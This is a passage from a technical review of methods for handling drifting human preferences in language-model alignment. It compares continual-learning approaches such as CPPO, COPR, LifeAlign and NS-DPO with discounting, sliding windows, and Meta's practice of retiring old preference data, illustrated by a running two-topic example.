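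CPPO's own contribution is in the policy's training. It modifies PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that caps how far each step can move the policy. For each response x, CPPO multiplies the usual learning term by a weight α(x) and the penalty for moving away from the earlier policy by a weight β(x). Leaving aside a term for estimating future reward, the policy maximizes the average of

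α(x) × learning term − β(x) × (log P_new(x) − log P_earlier(x))².

The weights depend on the response's probability under the policy and its reward model score. "High" and "low" mean at least k standard deviations above or below the average.

| Probability | Reward | What CPPO assumes | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The policy already does well here | raised | raised |
| High | Low | The policy has overfitted to a poor response | raised | lowered |
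| Low | High | A good response that the policy rarely gives | raised | lowered |
| Low | Low | Noise | lowered | lowered |
| Anything else | Anything else | Normal | 1 | 1 |

In one version the weights change linearly with distance from the average. In the other, gradient descent finds weights that satisfy the inequalities in the table for each set of responses.

To score the resulting policies, Zhang and colleagues used the average reward from the large reference model.

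| Method | Score after the first domain | Final score, both domains | Drop on the first domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.629 | 2.612 | 0.080 |
| PPO with EWC | 2.833 | 2.801 | 0.040 |
| PPO with learning without forgetting | 2.822 | 2.824 | 0.030 |
| PPO retrained on both domains | 2.629 | 2.666 | 0.061 |
| CPPO with learned weights | 3.180 | 3.207 | −0.161 |

CPPO improved on the first domain while training on the second. But it also beat full retraining, which has access to all the data, and it already led PPO by 0.55 before there was anything to forget. Its final lead was 0.60, so most of the gain comes from better training in general rather than from less forgetting. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result of retraining to PPO's instability. CPPO's summaries had less word overlap with human-written ones than those from retraining did (ROUGE 0.179 against 0.200). When people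 rated summaries of 100 posts by larger versions of the policies, CPPO averaged 4.73, PPO 4.37 and human authors 4.90.

### COPR and LifeAlign

*COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to three tasks: answering questions from HH-RLHF, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing film reviews. The method trains the policy directly on preference data. A weakness of plain DPO here is that its loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, so repeatedly replaying the same stored pairs widens their gap without limit.

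COPR instead trains the policy to match a fixed target. To compute the target, it multiplies the earlier policy's probability for each response to a prompt by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. The reward is a bounded number that depends on the raters' ranking, so the target probabilities never reach 0 or 1. COPR also stores the old targets for a sample of old prompts and constrains the updated policy to end up no further from them than it was when the new task began. A multiplier on this constraint rises while the policy violates it and falls once the constraint is met.

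After all three tasks, COPR averaged 0.778 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.786 for full retraining, 0.758 for DPO with 5% of the old data replayed, and 0.742 for CPPO. COPR's responses were also more varied, with 66% of their two-word sequences distinct, against 42% for DPO with replay. CPPO did worse here partly because it depends on a reward model that MAS updates, and Zhang and colleagues found that MAS works less well across different tasks than across different topics in one task.

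COPR's scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.019, more than the 0.013 lost by a model trained only on the preferred answers with an EWC penalty. But that model's final average was only 0.736. A model can forget less because it learned less, so a measure of forgetting means little without the final score.

Li and colleagues considered both benchmarks too narrow and put six datasets in sequence, covering instruction following, general answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and factual accuracy. LifeAlign, their method, keeps up to a fixed number of old pairs, adding a random 20% of each new dataset. It also changes the DPO loss. Where r is the policy's score gap between the preferred and rejected responses, the loss becomes

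−(1 − σ(r))² log σ(r).

The factor in front of the loss shrinks it on pairs the model already ranks correctly. The factor is 0.04 at σ(r) = 0.8 and 0.64 at σ(r) = 0.2. Old pairs therefore change the model mainly when it has forgotten how to rank them.

This has a drawback when labels are noisy, because the loss is no longer lowest when σ(d) equals the share of votes. On a stable topic that splits raters 80–20, the loss is lowest when σ(d) is about 63%, so the model becomes less decisive than the raters.

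After training on each dataset, LifeAlign edits the parameter changes before adding them to the model. It decomposes them into directions and drops the weakest as noise, keeping at least 90% of the total squared size. It then splits the rest into a part that lies along the directions of earlier updates and a part at right angles to them. It adds the right-angled part in full and halves the part along earlier directions, which Li and colleagues treat as conflict.

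They trained Qwen 2.5, an open model of 7 billion parameters, on the sequence and had another language model judge the responses.

| Method | Final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| L2P (learned prompts for each task) | 34.0 | +3.3 |
| EWC | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| CPPO | 46.1 | −10.2 |
| Replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Training on all six datasets at once | 57.0 | not applicable |

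L2P has the best backward transfer but the worst final score, so retention alone is again a poor guide to overall performance. Most of LifeAlign's advantage over replay comes from the editing step, which alone raised the score from 49.1 to 55.6, while the new loss alone raised it to 51.8. The advantage also depends on the starting model. LifeAlign scored 60.8 against 57.3 for replay with Llama 3.1, but only 60.1 against 59.4 with Mistral.

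### Adapting to a changed policy without new labels

MetaRM targets the covariate shift that reinforcement learning itself causes, even when no new batch has arrived. In Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, it alternates between unlabeled responses from the current policy and the original labeled pairs:

1. The developer samples several responses per prompt from the current policy and computes how far apart the reward model's scores for them are.
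2. A trial step moves the parameters in the direction that spreads those scores further apart.
3. At the trial parameters, the developer computes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the original pairs, and its gradient.
4. The developer returns to the parameters from before the trial step and applies that gradient there.

Dou and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, this gives more influence to original pairs whose gradients also help separate the new responses. Accuracy on held-out original pairs stayed close to that of ordinary training.

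They repeated the whole cycle for several rounds with Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters and compared each round's policy with the model before reinforcement learning. On 100 prompts about harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy 44%, 65%, 69% and 64% of the time after rounds one to four. On helpfulness, the figures were 39%, 62%, 73% and 67%. For summaries, the win rate rose from 51% to 78% over four rounds and fell to 72% in the fifth. With 100 prompts, each final drop could be due to chance, but the win rate fell in the last round on all three tasks, and human judges found the same pattern.

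The trial step rewards any difference between the scores of two new responses, and only the old labels determine which response should score higher. If those labels are still right, MetaRM extends them to a new kind of response without further labeling. On topic A, where current raters no longer want cautious answers, it would make the reward model better at picking out those answers in the current policy's writing.

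### Preparing the earlier model

More recent work moves the safeguard to before the update. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that safeguards at update time only help if whoever does the later training uses them. Their method, FRPO, trains the original policy so that its reward stays high under any later change within a fixed KL divergence. This is a worst-case problem, but it reduces to maximizing

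−λ log E[e^(−r/λ)]

on the policy's own responses, with the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. For large λ, this is roughly the average reward minus its variance divided by 2λ, so the method favors policies that seldom give bad responses. After training on math and then on code, an FRPO policy had 22% higher accuracy on a math benchmark than one trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

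FRPO makes accidental forgetting harder, but it also makes it harder to correct a model deliberately when preferences drift. If every policy within the chosen distance does well by the old reward, a policy that follows a reversed preference must lie outside that distance.

Few studies have systematically compared these methods. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) notes that earlier work on preference training under domain shift mostly examined one method at a time.

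### When the judgment itself reverses

The benchmarks so far present different kinds of material in sequence, such as posts about relationships and then posts about books. Raters' judgments of the earlier material don't change, so it is always desirable for the model to retain them. LifeAlign's sequence of harmlessness and then helpfulness comes closest to a conflict between old and new preferences, but the prompts also differ between the two stages.

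The methods' objectives assume that old preferences remain valid. CPPO and COPR both look for a policy that satisfies every preference learned so far, and LifeAlign maximizes the fit to old and new preferences together. Zhang and colleagues introduce CPPO with the example of government policy and public views changing during the Covid-19 pandemic, when old judgments did go out of date, but their experiment tests only a change of forum.

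A model with a single parameter θ shows what the penalty methods do with a reversal. Suppose the old data put θ at +1 and the new data would put it at −1. With a quadratic loss and an EWC penalty, the developer minimizes

½(θ + 1)² + (λF/2)(θ − 1)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = (λF − 1)/(λF + 1). If the penalty is as strong as the new evidence, λF = 1 and θ is 0, a 50–50 preference that neither the old nor the current raters hold. A weaker penalty of λF = 0.25 gives θ = −0.6, and a stronger one of λF = 3 gives θ = +0.5, which is still on the old raters' side.

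Further batches move θ toward −1 slowly. If the importance grows with each batch, two more batches pointing to −1 move θ to −1/3 and then to −1/2. These are the averages of +1 and the −1s so far, so the penalty gives the same result as pooling all the data with equal weight.

In the running example, suppose topic A has one parameter, the score gap in favor of the direct answer. The old batch puts it at −1.39. For a gap that matches a vote share q, the EWC importance of each label is q(1 − q), here 0.16, or 112 for the 700 old labels. Adding the penalty ½ × 112 × (gap + 1.39)² to the total loss on the 300 new labels gives a gap of −0.35, or 41% for the direct answer. Retraining on everything gave 38%. The results are close because, at this strength, the penalty is a quadratic approximation to the old batch's loss. EWC therefore still favors the outdated answer, as retraining on everything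 does. Topic B has its own parameter, which does not change. In a real network, topics share parameters, and the penalty would only slow the damage to topic B.

LifeAlign's editing step reaches the same midpoint by a different method. If the earlier update moved θ from 0 to +1, a correction to −1 is a change of −2 that lies entirely along the earlier direction. Applying that change at half strength reduces it to −1, so θ lands at 0. COPR's constraint is stricter because any update that follows the reversal moves the policy away from the stored targets on topic A. The multiplier then rises and pushes the policy back toward the cautious answer.

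If CPPO's reward model has learned the reversal, the cautious answer on topic A has a high probability and a low reward, so the weights make the policy learn from it and stop retaining it. This is the right response to drift. But CPPO's derivation assumes that the new reward model scores old answers about as the earlier one did, and MAS trains the reward model to do so. The reward model would therefore keep the outdated judgment.

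The usual measures would hide this. A model that favors the cautious answer on topic A and refusals on topic B agrees with 81% of the old batch's labels, while one that has correctly switched to the direct answer on A and kept the refusals on B agrees with 29%. The corrected model's backward transfer is −52 points, and a model that ignored the new batch scores 0, so a developer who selects for low forgetting would pick the wrong model. On Last, the corrected model leads the one that ignored the new batch by only 54 to 51.

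### AIF-Gen

*AIF-Gen* (Mohammadzadeh, Chmura and colleagues, 2026), a platform for generating synthetic preference data, provides some testing under reversals. It can change the prompts, the preferences, or both over time, either abruptly or gradually. Changing only the preferences produces pure concept shift, which the Reddit and film-review benchmarks lack. The platform has 18 datasets in four groups, and a language model checked their quality. The setting is applications such as personalized tutoring, where a user's preferences shift during the interaction.

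The team ran DPO, PPO and CPPO on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. DPO partly adapted to the training data but did poorly on held-out data when preferences changed. CPPO generally had higher average scores in training and adapted better when topics and preferences changed together, but on held-out data its performance fell to PPO's level. So CPPO's weighting, which had looked strong on two Reddit domains, brought no lasting gain once preferences changed too.

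The evidence is thin because Mohammadzadeh and colleagues report these results in words, use a model that is tiny by current standards, and deliberately made the preferred and rejected responses hard to tell apart, which could pull every method toward the same score. They conclude more broadly that the algorithm has to suit the kind of change. In the running example, a developer who knew that only topic A had reversed could replay all 100 old pairs on topic B and none on topic A. The pooled labels would then favor the direct answer 80% of the time on topic A and refusals 90% of the time on topic B, without any penalty. This approach requires a drift test on each topic before the update, and the test on topic B needs relabeled pairs.

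## How does discounting old comparisons work?

Discounting weights each comparison by its age, so old pairs lose influence gradually instead of dropping out by chance, as they can when replay samples them. Son and colleagues turned their time-dependent Bradley-Terry model into a discounting method called non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO).

### From a dated score to a discounted loss

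In the time-dependent model the score takes the date t as a third input:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, t) = σ(r(x, y₁, t) − r(x, y₂, t)).

The developer wants the scores for the present step, T. (Whether the present deserves that priority is a separate question.) All the labels come from earlier steps, and most pairs have a single label from a single step, so fitting separate scores for every step would leave very little data for each and none for T. Son and colleagues fit only the scores for T. They treat an old label as if a current rater had given it, but with a weight that shrinks with age:

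loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(r(x, preferred response, T) − r(x, rejected response, T)).

Pairs from the newest step, T − 1, have weight 1. As γ approaches 1 the loss becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The rest of the derivation follows DPO, with the policy's own score, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), standing in for r(x, y, T). Write h for the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The NS-DPO loss is then

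−Σ γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(h),

which takes no more computation than DPO.

In each training step, a pair pushes the policy with a force proportional to γ^(T − t − 1) × σ(−h). The first factor shrinks as the pair ages, and the second is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. With γ = 0.95, a pair 30 steps older than the newest has a force of 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.17 if the policy ranks it wrongly by a gap of 1.39. A new pair that the policy ranks correctly by the same gap has a force of 1 × 0.2 = 0.20. Old labels can therefore still strongly affect a policy that has moved away from them.

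The forces balance when σ(h) equals the weighted share of votes. On topic A of the running example, if each old label has weight w, the direct answer has 140w + 240 votes out of 700w + 300. It wins when

140w + 240 > 350w + 150, or w < 90/210 = 0.43.

With γ = 0.95, the old batch has to be at least 17 steps older than the new one. That is about four months if a step is a week and more than four years if it is a quarter, so the effect of a discount factor depends on the unit of time the developer chooses. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) uses a much shorter timescale, applying a decaying weight in DPO to the turns of a single conversation, because what the user wants can change while they talk.

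### What a factor of 0.95 keeps

Suppose a developer collects the same number of pairs in each of 100 steps and sets γ = 0.95, the value Son and colleagues used in two of their experiments. The weights add up to (1 − 0.95^100) / 0.05 = 19.9, compared with 100 if every step counted fully. The newest 13 or 14 steps carry half of the total. The older 50 steps carry

(0.95^50 − 0.95^100) / (1 − 0.95^100) = 7%.

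Uneven weights also make the estimate noisier. The usual measure is the effective sample size, (Σ weights)² / Σ (weights²), which gives the number of equally weighted labels that would produce the same sampling error. Here, 100 steps of labels have an effective sample size of about 38.5 steps, so a developer who applies this discount to preferences that haven't changed increases the sampling error by about 60%.

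Smaller total weight also makes each training update smaller. Son and colleagues rescaled the gradients in their synthetic experiment to compensate, but still found that lower values of γ needed more training steps because only the newest pairs contributed much.

### Learning error and tracking error

Son and colleagues split the error of the fitted scores into learning error, which comes from having a finite number of noisy labels, and tracking error, which comes from labels that were accurate when raters gave them but no longer match current preferences. On topic A, the pooled share for the direct answer is 38%, while current raters would give 80%. This 42-point gap is tracking error, because 70% of the labels are old and favor the direct answer 60 points less often than current raters would. The learning error is only about 1.3 points.

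Lowering the weight of the old labels trades one error for the other:

| Weight of each old label | Topic A: expected share for the direct answer | Tracking error, points | Learning error (standard error), points | Topic B: total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 42 | 1.3 | 100 |
| 0.43 | 50% | 30 | 1.4 | 43 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 22 | 1.6 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 11 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 0 | 80% | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |

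For a single topic with an old and a new batch, the weight that minimizes the expected squared error has a simple form. Let n be the number of old labels, δ the gap between the old and new vote shares, and v the variance of one label (0.16 when raters split 80–20). The best weight is

w = v / (v + nδ²).

On topic A, where δ is 0.6, the best weight is 0.0006, so the developer might as well drop the old labels. If the vote share had moved by only two points, the best weight would be 0.36. A weight in the middle of the range is right only for small drift, at least when the old batch is this large. In the formula, the best weight also depends on the batch's size, which a discount factor based on age alone does not account for.

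All of topic B's labels have the same age, so discounting multiplies their weights by the same factor and keeps their split at 90–10, which a small replay sample may not do. But when w = 0.1, the topic's share of the total training weight falls from 9% to less than 3%. In a network that uses the same parameters for both topics, topic B's labels then do less to counteract the effect of topic A's labels on predictions for topic B.

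### The variation budget and the regret bound

How much discounting costs in general depends on how much preferences move. Son and colleagues analyze log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to e^(φ(x, y)·θ). Here φ is a fixed list of d features of the prompt and response, and θ is a list of d adjustable parameters. If θ*ₜ denotes the parameters of the best policy at step t, the variation budget B_T is an upper limit on the total distance these parameters travel:

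Σ ‖θ*ₜ₊₁ − θ*ₜ‖ ≤ B_T, summed over the steps before T.

The budget limits only the total distance the best parameters move, so the change can be sudden or gradual. In the synthetic experiment below, they move along a quarter circle of radius 2 over 33 steps, a distance of about 3.1. A single jump between the same endpoints would cover 2.8. If a preference shifts and then returns, both movements count toward the budget.

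The bound on learning error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. The bound on tracking error is proportional to B_T / (T(1 − γ)^(3/2) √n), so raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes it 11 times larger. A low γ has its own cost, because a further factor, √(T(1 − γ)), multiplies both parts when the analysis converts errors in the parameters into lost reward. Son and colleagues balance these effects by setting

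γ = 1 − √(B_T / (dT)).

The regret is the gap in expected current reward between the best policy and the trained one. With this γ, it is at most of order d × √B_T × n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Standard bounds without drift shrink as n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data with drift, compared with four times as much without it.

The rate is slower because discounting limits how many steps still carry significant weight. That number is proportional to 1/(1 − γ) = √(dT/B_T), so it grows only with the square root of the collection period T. An error that shrinks with the square root of the number of labels carrying significant weight therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4).

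The bound assumes that the developer knows B_T, that every step contributes a similar number of pairs, and that the prompts come from the same distribution at every date. Topic B violates the last assumption because it has old prompts and no new ones. The bound also shrinks only if B_T grows more slowly than √T. If preferences drift at a steady speed forever, B_T grows in proportion to T, and the bound gets worse as old data piles up. The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that drift must do this much harm. Son and colleagues note that an earlier guarantee for DPO with noisy labels and no drift has the same n^(−1/4) order.

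### Sliding windows and bandits

A sliding window is an alternative to fading labels out. It gives full weight to every pair from the last w steps and none to anything older, so it retires data at a fixed age. Both methods come from research on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action, sees a reward and tries to lose as little as possible. *Weighted Gaussian Process Bandits for Non-stationary Environments* (2021) lists them alongside a third strategy, occasionally restarting from scratch.

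A window of 39 steps has about the same effective sample size as γ = 0.95 over 100 steps, and its labels have about the same average age, 18 or 19 steps. Under slow, steady drift the two would therefore make similar errors. They differ after a sudden change:

| Time since a sudden change | Weight on outdated labels, γ = 0.95 | Weight on outdated labels, 39-step window |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 60% | 74% |
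| 39 steps | 13% | 0% |
| 50 steps | 7% | 0% |

Discounting reacts faster at first, but the window eventually removes old labels completely, whereas a discounted label's weight never quite reaches zero. The window also deletes every label on a topic that no one has asked about for 39 steps.

*Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (Russac, Vernade and Cappé, 2019) developed the discounted regression that NS-DPO takes its weights from. Its motivating example is online recommendation, where data about customers' interests gradually becomes obsolete. In its analysis, a discount factor γ corresponds roughly to a window of D = log(T) / (1 − γ) steps. D is longer than the 39 steps above because it marks the age beyond which old data can do almost no harm to the estimate, and it is a poor measure of the estimate's precision.

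In their setting, discounting needs less storage than a sliding window. A linear model can keep a running total, multiply it by γ before adding each new observation, and then discard the observation. A sliding window has to store observations so that it can subtract them later. Neural networks have no exact running total, so NS-DPO needs the old pairs. Elastic weight consolidation, the penalty on changing important parameters, keeps an approximate running total, and a developer could multiply its stored importance by γ before each update. In the running example, the direct answer would then win once the importance fell below 58% of its original value. This threshold differs from 43% because the penalty only approximates the old loss.

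As the evidence about an action fades, the uncertainty in the bandit learner's estimate grows. The algorithm of Russac and colleagues favors uncertain actions, so it eventually tries the neglected one again. A stored dataset has no such mechanism, so the evidence on topic B only fades. A developer could add one by tracking the total weight left on each topic and ordering fresh labels when it runs low.

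### How Son and colleagues tested it

All four experiments measure reward accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the policy's implied score ranks the preferred response higher. The test pairs always reflect the preferences at step 101, after 100 steps of training data.

The synthetic experiment has eight parameters, 16 possible responses per prompt and 20 training pairs per step, or 2,000 in all. The true preference stays constant for 33 steps, rotates for the next 33 and is then constant again. Over ten repetitions, ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 80% for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97, and above that range it began to behave like DPO. A sliding window of 33 steps, which covers only the final stable period, was about as accurate but took more training steps. Longer windows did worse because they included conflicting labels. Putting this experiment's budget of 3.1 into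 the formula for γ gives 0.94, which is within the range that worked.

Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters in their language model experiments. To test gradual drift, they used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions with each country's split of answers. Labels followed US opinion for the first 33 steps, then a gradually shifting mixture of US opinion and that of Germany, Japan or Brazil, and finally the other country's opinion alone. With 10,000 pairs for each country, NS-DPO reached more than 60% accuracy, against about 55% for DPO. They kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 points, which makes the drift stronger than it would be across all questions.

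They also tried the most direct remedy for a missing date, writing the time step into the prompt and training with ordinary DPO, but it made no meaningful difference. In principle, this lets the policy learn a separate preference for each date. But the policy would have to learn from a few thousand examples how a number in the prompt relates to opinions, and then extrapolate to step 101, which never appears in training.

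The UltraFeedback experiment produced a sudden switch. UltraFeedback is a public collection of prompts with several responses to each. Son and colleagues took 10,000 training pairs and 500 test pairs and scattered the training pairs at random over the 100 steps. One reward model, PairRM, supplied the labels before the switch, and another, ArmoRM, supplied them from then on. They also controlled the share of training pairs on which the two models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. The timing of the switch determines how much of the old labeler is left after discounting:

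| Step at which the labeler changes | Share of labels from the old one | Share of weight on the old one, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 7% |
| 66 | 65% | 16% |
| 81 | 80% | 35% |

This explains why NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy in every condition, while DPO learned the old preference when the switch came late and most pairs had flipped. The gap reached 20 points, far more than chance could produce with 500 test pairs. The methods did about equally well when the two labelers disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer.

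The last dataset uses 15,000 training and 2,000 test pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The labels first follow ArmoRM's score for helpfulness and later its score for safety. After a sudden switch, the advantage of NS-DPO again grew as the switch came closer to the present. With a gradual change between steps 33 and 66, it beat DPO by more than 10 points, though its performance depended on γ. (The formula Son and colleagues print for the gradual change runs the mixture backward, from safety to helpfulness, which looks like a slip.)

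They also ran UltraFeedback with one labeler throughout, to check whether discounting does harm when preferences haven't changed. NS-DPO matched DPO, and they conclude that developers can safely use NS-DPO without knowing whether preferences have drifted.

### How far the results carry

In the sudden-switch experiment on HH-RLHF, Son and colleagues set the discount factor using information that a real developer wouldn't have. They used γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − c), where c is the step at which they themselves had changed the labels. This is the bandit formula for the equivalent window, with the window set to the time since the change. For a switch at step 81, γ is 0.76 and the old labels keep 0.4% of the total weight. The experiment therefore tests something close to deleting the outdated data on a known date.

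The random dates also make the problem simpler than it would be in a real archive. Old and new pairs have the same kinds of prompts and responses, so there is concept shift without covariate shift. In a real archive, the old responses come from older models. Discounting them moves the training data closer to what the current model writes, which may help, but it also gives less weight to labels that are still correct.

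The benefit also depends on the size of the simulated drift. NS-DPO had a clear advantage on UltraFeedback only when nearly every pair had changed sides. If relabeling 200 pairs suggested that 20% had changed, discounting would have no visible benefit, based on these experiments. To see one, a developer would need a concentrated reversal like topic A's, and a single factor for the whole dataset would then be poorly targeted because it discounts topic B's comparisons just as fast.

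The finding that NS-DPO works about equally well across a wide range of γ is also somewhat suspect, because accuracy is as insensitive to γ as it was to swapped labels. On topic A, accuracy on new labels is 80% for any weight on old comparisons below 0.43 and 20% for any weight above it. Log loss on the same labels, which also measures how well the predicted shares match the votes, falls from 0.68 at a weight of 0.4 to 0.53 at 0.1 and 0.50 at 0. A developer who chooses γ by testing on a held-out part of the newest batch should therefore compare losses rather than accuracies.

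Even then, the newest batch has no pairs on topic B, so the test would lead to a weight of 0 without detecting the harm to that topic. As with replay, a separate weight for each topic is safer, but each weight requires a drift test on its topic.

The result without drift is only partly reassuring. Discounting at γ = 0.95 reduces the 10,000 training pairs to the equivalent of about 3,850. With 500 test pairs, sampling error is about two points, so the test would not detect a small loss of accuracy. A rare topic with a few dozen pairs could lose more accuracy than the average shows.

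*PEARL* (2026) addresses uneven drift in a different setting, where a system learns individual users' preferences and only some users change. It adapts its regularization to its own prediction errors so that it can forget selectively. The drift was again simulated, with 75% of users reversing their preferences over three rounds of training and then keeping them fixed. After ten rounds, *PEARL* was ahead of a greedy baseline that doesn't explore by an average of 3.6 points over 20 runs. Part of that lead comes from exploration during the change, which is impossible with a fixed set of old comparisons.

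### Comparing only feedback from the same moment

Another way to handle old labels is to give every label full weight but never compare an old judgment with a new one. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) does this for agents that learn video games while a person watches and continuously rates them. The ratings come from 50 people and three games, with five minutes of feedback for bowling and ten each for a treasure hunt and hide and seek.

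People's standards change during such a session. A viewer may reward an agent for exploring at first and penalize the same behavior later, when they expect it to head for the goal. Ji and Chen found nearly identical stretches of play, at least 100 time steps apart, that the same person had rated very differently. Those differences alone could be noise, and Ji and Chen ran no repeat test to rule that out.

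Their method, Pref-GUIDE Individual, converts the ratings into preference pairs:

1. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which span five seconds, and assumes that the person's standard is constant within them.
2. It compares every stretch of play in the window with every other, which gives 45 pairs.
3. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the rating scale, it records a tie, with a label of 0.5.
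4. It trains a Bradley-Terry reward model for that person on all the pairs.

If a person's ratings all drop by the same amount over a session, the drop cancels out of every comparison. The drawback is that an early stretch is never compared directly with a late one, so the reward model has to infer how they compare.

Ji and Chen then let the agents continue training on the learned reward with no human present, and compared them with agents trained using GUIDE, an earlier method that predicts the raw ratings. With ratings from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE Individual did better than GUIDE in all three games. With ratings from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Removing either the time window or the tie range lowered performance. The window result is the better evidence of drift, because if the ratings were merely noisy, comparing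 across the whole session should have worked at least as well.

A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, evaluates each pair with the reward models of all 50 people and uses the average result as a soft label. It did best overall, and beat the expert-designed reward in the two games that had one. It still performed well when Ji and Chen included the less reliable raters. Averaging reduces differences between people, which discounting by date doesn't address.

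The window would add little for chatbot comparisons because raters already judge both responses at the same moment, so a general rise or fall in their standards cancels out of the label. The window also wouldn't correct for a reversal in which answer raters prefer, since each old comparison on topic A was made at a single moment, and 80% of them still favor the cautious answer.

### What dated votes show

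Dated votes from real users support this distinction between standards and preferences. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and pick one, call a tie or vote that both are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, partly because returning voters grew harsher and partly because newcomers started out harsher.

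The relative judgments barely changed. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share had no trend, and the 95% interval for its total change over more than seven months was −1.9 to +1.9 points. The share fell by up to 9.4 points in 2023, but that drop was measured on few votes and early models.

If a developer halved the weight of such votes for each month of age, eight months with equal numbers of votes would have the statistical strength of about three months, and the discount would correct almost nothing. For the absolute judgments, Chen and colleagues did better than discounting by estimating each month's shift from votes on other pairs of unchanged models and subtracting it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

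This evidence doesn't rule out a reversal on a single topic, as with topic A. The stronger model's share is an average over all prompts, and a reversal on one topic could be too small to show in that average or be canceled out by a reversal on another. Arena's voters also follow no guidelines, so the data don't include the sudden changes that new guidelines bring.

Other work on dated data favors recent material without supporting a hard cutoff. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that further pretraining on five-year-old text gave worse results than pretraining on text from the current year, at every cutoff date and in both fields it examined. It also simulated a fixed budget for expert labels on cybersecurity data, drawing examples either from all earlier years or only from the latest one, and recommends using recency to decide what experts should label first. It does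 not recommend discarding old data, and it advises developers to keep timestamps and choose the mix of old and new data by testing on recent examples. Its labels are expert annotations rather than preferences between two responses, so none of this work tests discounting on preference pairs with real collection dates.

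## When are older batches retired, and what is lost?

The developers who have described how they retire older preference data chose by hand which batches to drop, rather than using a sliding window that retires every batch at a fixed age. Meta's reports of 2023 and 2024 give the clearest accounts.

### What Meta kept and dropped

In 2023, Meta kept old data in Llama 2's reward models. It trained them on 1.4 million comparisons of its own and about 1.5 million from public datasets, one of which dates from 2020. Meta first used the public data as a stopgap while it began collecting its own. *Llama 2* reports that Meta kept the public data because its experiments showed no negative transfer, meaning that the data did not make the reward models worse. Meta also hoped that broader data would help the reward models generalize and leave the policy fewer weaknesses to exploit.

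Public data could not replace fresh comparisons, though. Meta found that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses from a newer policy, so it collected comparisons of the latest models' responses before each round of tuning. A public reward model from the Open Assistant project matched 53.8% of Meta's held-out helpfulness labels, compared with 63.2% for Meta's own model, but the public model was also much smaller.

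The finding of no negative transfer is hard to interpret because wrong judgments on one topic barely change average accuracy. The public pairs could have been harmless overall but outdated on some topics.

For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta trained the reward model on all its preference data but used only the latest batches for DPO, and it kept this split through six rounds. For both, it dropped near-ties and kept only pairs in which the rater had called one response "better" or "significantly better" than the other.

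According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta used the latest batches "from various capabilities", such as coding or multilingual conversation. A capability with no recent batch would presumably keep its older one. If topics A and B of the running example were separate capabilities, this rule would retire the 700 old labels on topic A and keep the 100 on topic B. But Meta's categories were broad, and "general English" alone made up 82% of the comparisons. A topic as narrow as B would fall inside a larger category, and its old labels would be retired when that category got a new batch.

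### Why the reward model keeps what DPO drops

During reinforcement learning, a reward model has to score whatever the policy writes, including responses unlike any in the newest batch. Its scores are unreliable for kinds of responses that its training pairs don't cover, and the policy moves toward the ones that happen to score high. Old pairs reduce this problem even if the current policy would never write the responses in them.

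DPO trains only on the two responses in each pair. At the start of training, the policy is usually identical to the reference model, so the implied score gap is zero for every pair. Every pair's gradient therefore gets the same weight, σ(0) = 0.5, even if the policy would almost never write either response. Making a one-in-a-billion response even rarer affects the output only through parameters that likelier responses share. A pair from the latest model compares two answers that it might give, which is Meta's stated reason for using recent batches.

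That reason concerns covariate shift, but dropping old pairs from DPO also removes outdated judgments from that stage. A reward model trained on those pairs can still pass the judgments on to the policy. Before DPO in each round, Meta sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt from the latest model, used the reward model to pick the best, and trained the next policy to imitate it.

On topic A, a reward model trained on all 1,100 pairs scores the cautious answer 0.49 higher than the direct one. If the latest model gives the two answers equally often, the highest-scoring of ten samples is cautious unless all ten are direct, which happens once in 1,024 times. The policy therefore almost always gives the cautious answer when DPO starts.

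DPO on the new batch could undo this. The new labels imply a score gap of 1.39 in favor of the direct answer. With Meta's setting of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(1.39/0.1), or about a million, which would reverse even starting odds of a thousand to one against it. But training would have to get close to that optimum, and Meta notes that its DPO stage had fewer steps than the imitation stage before it.

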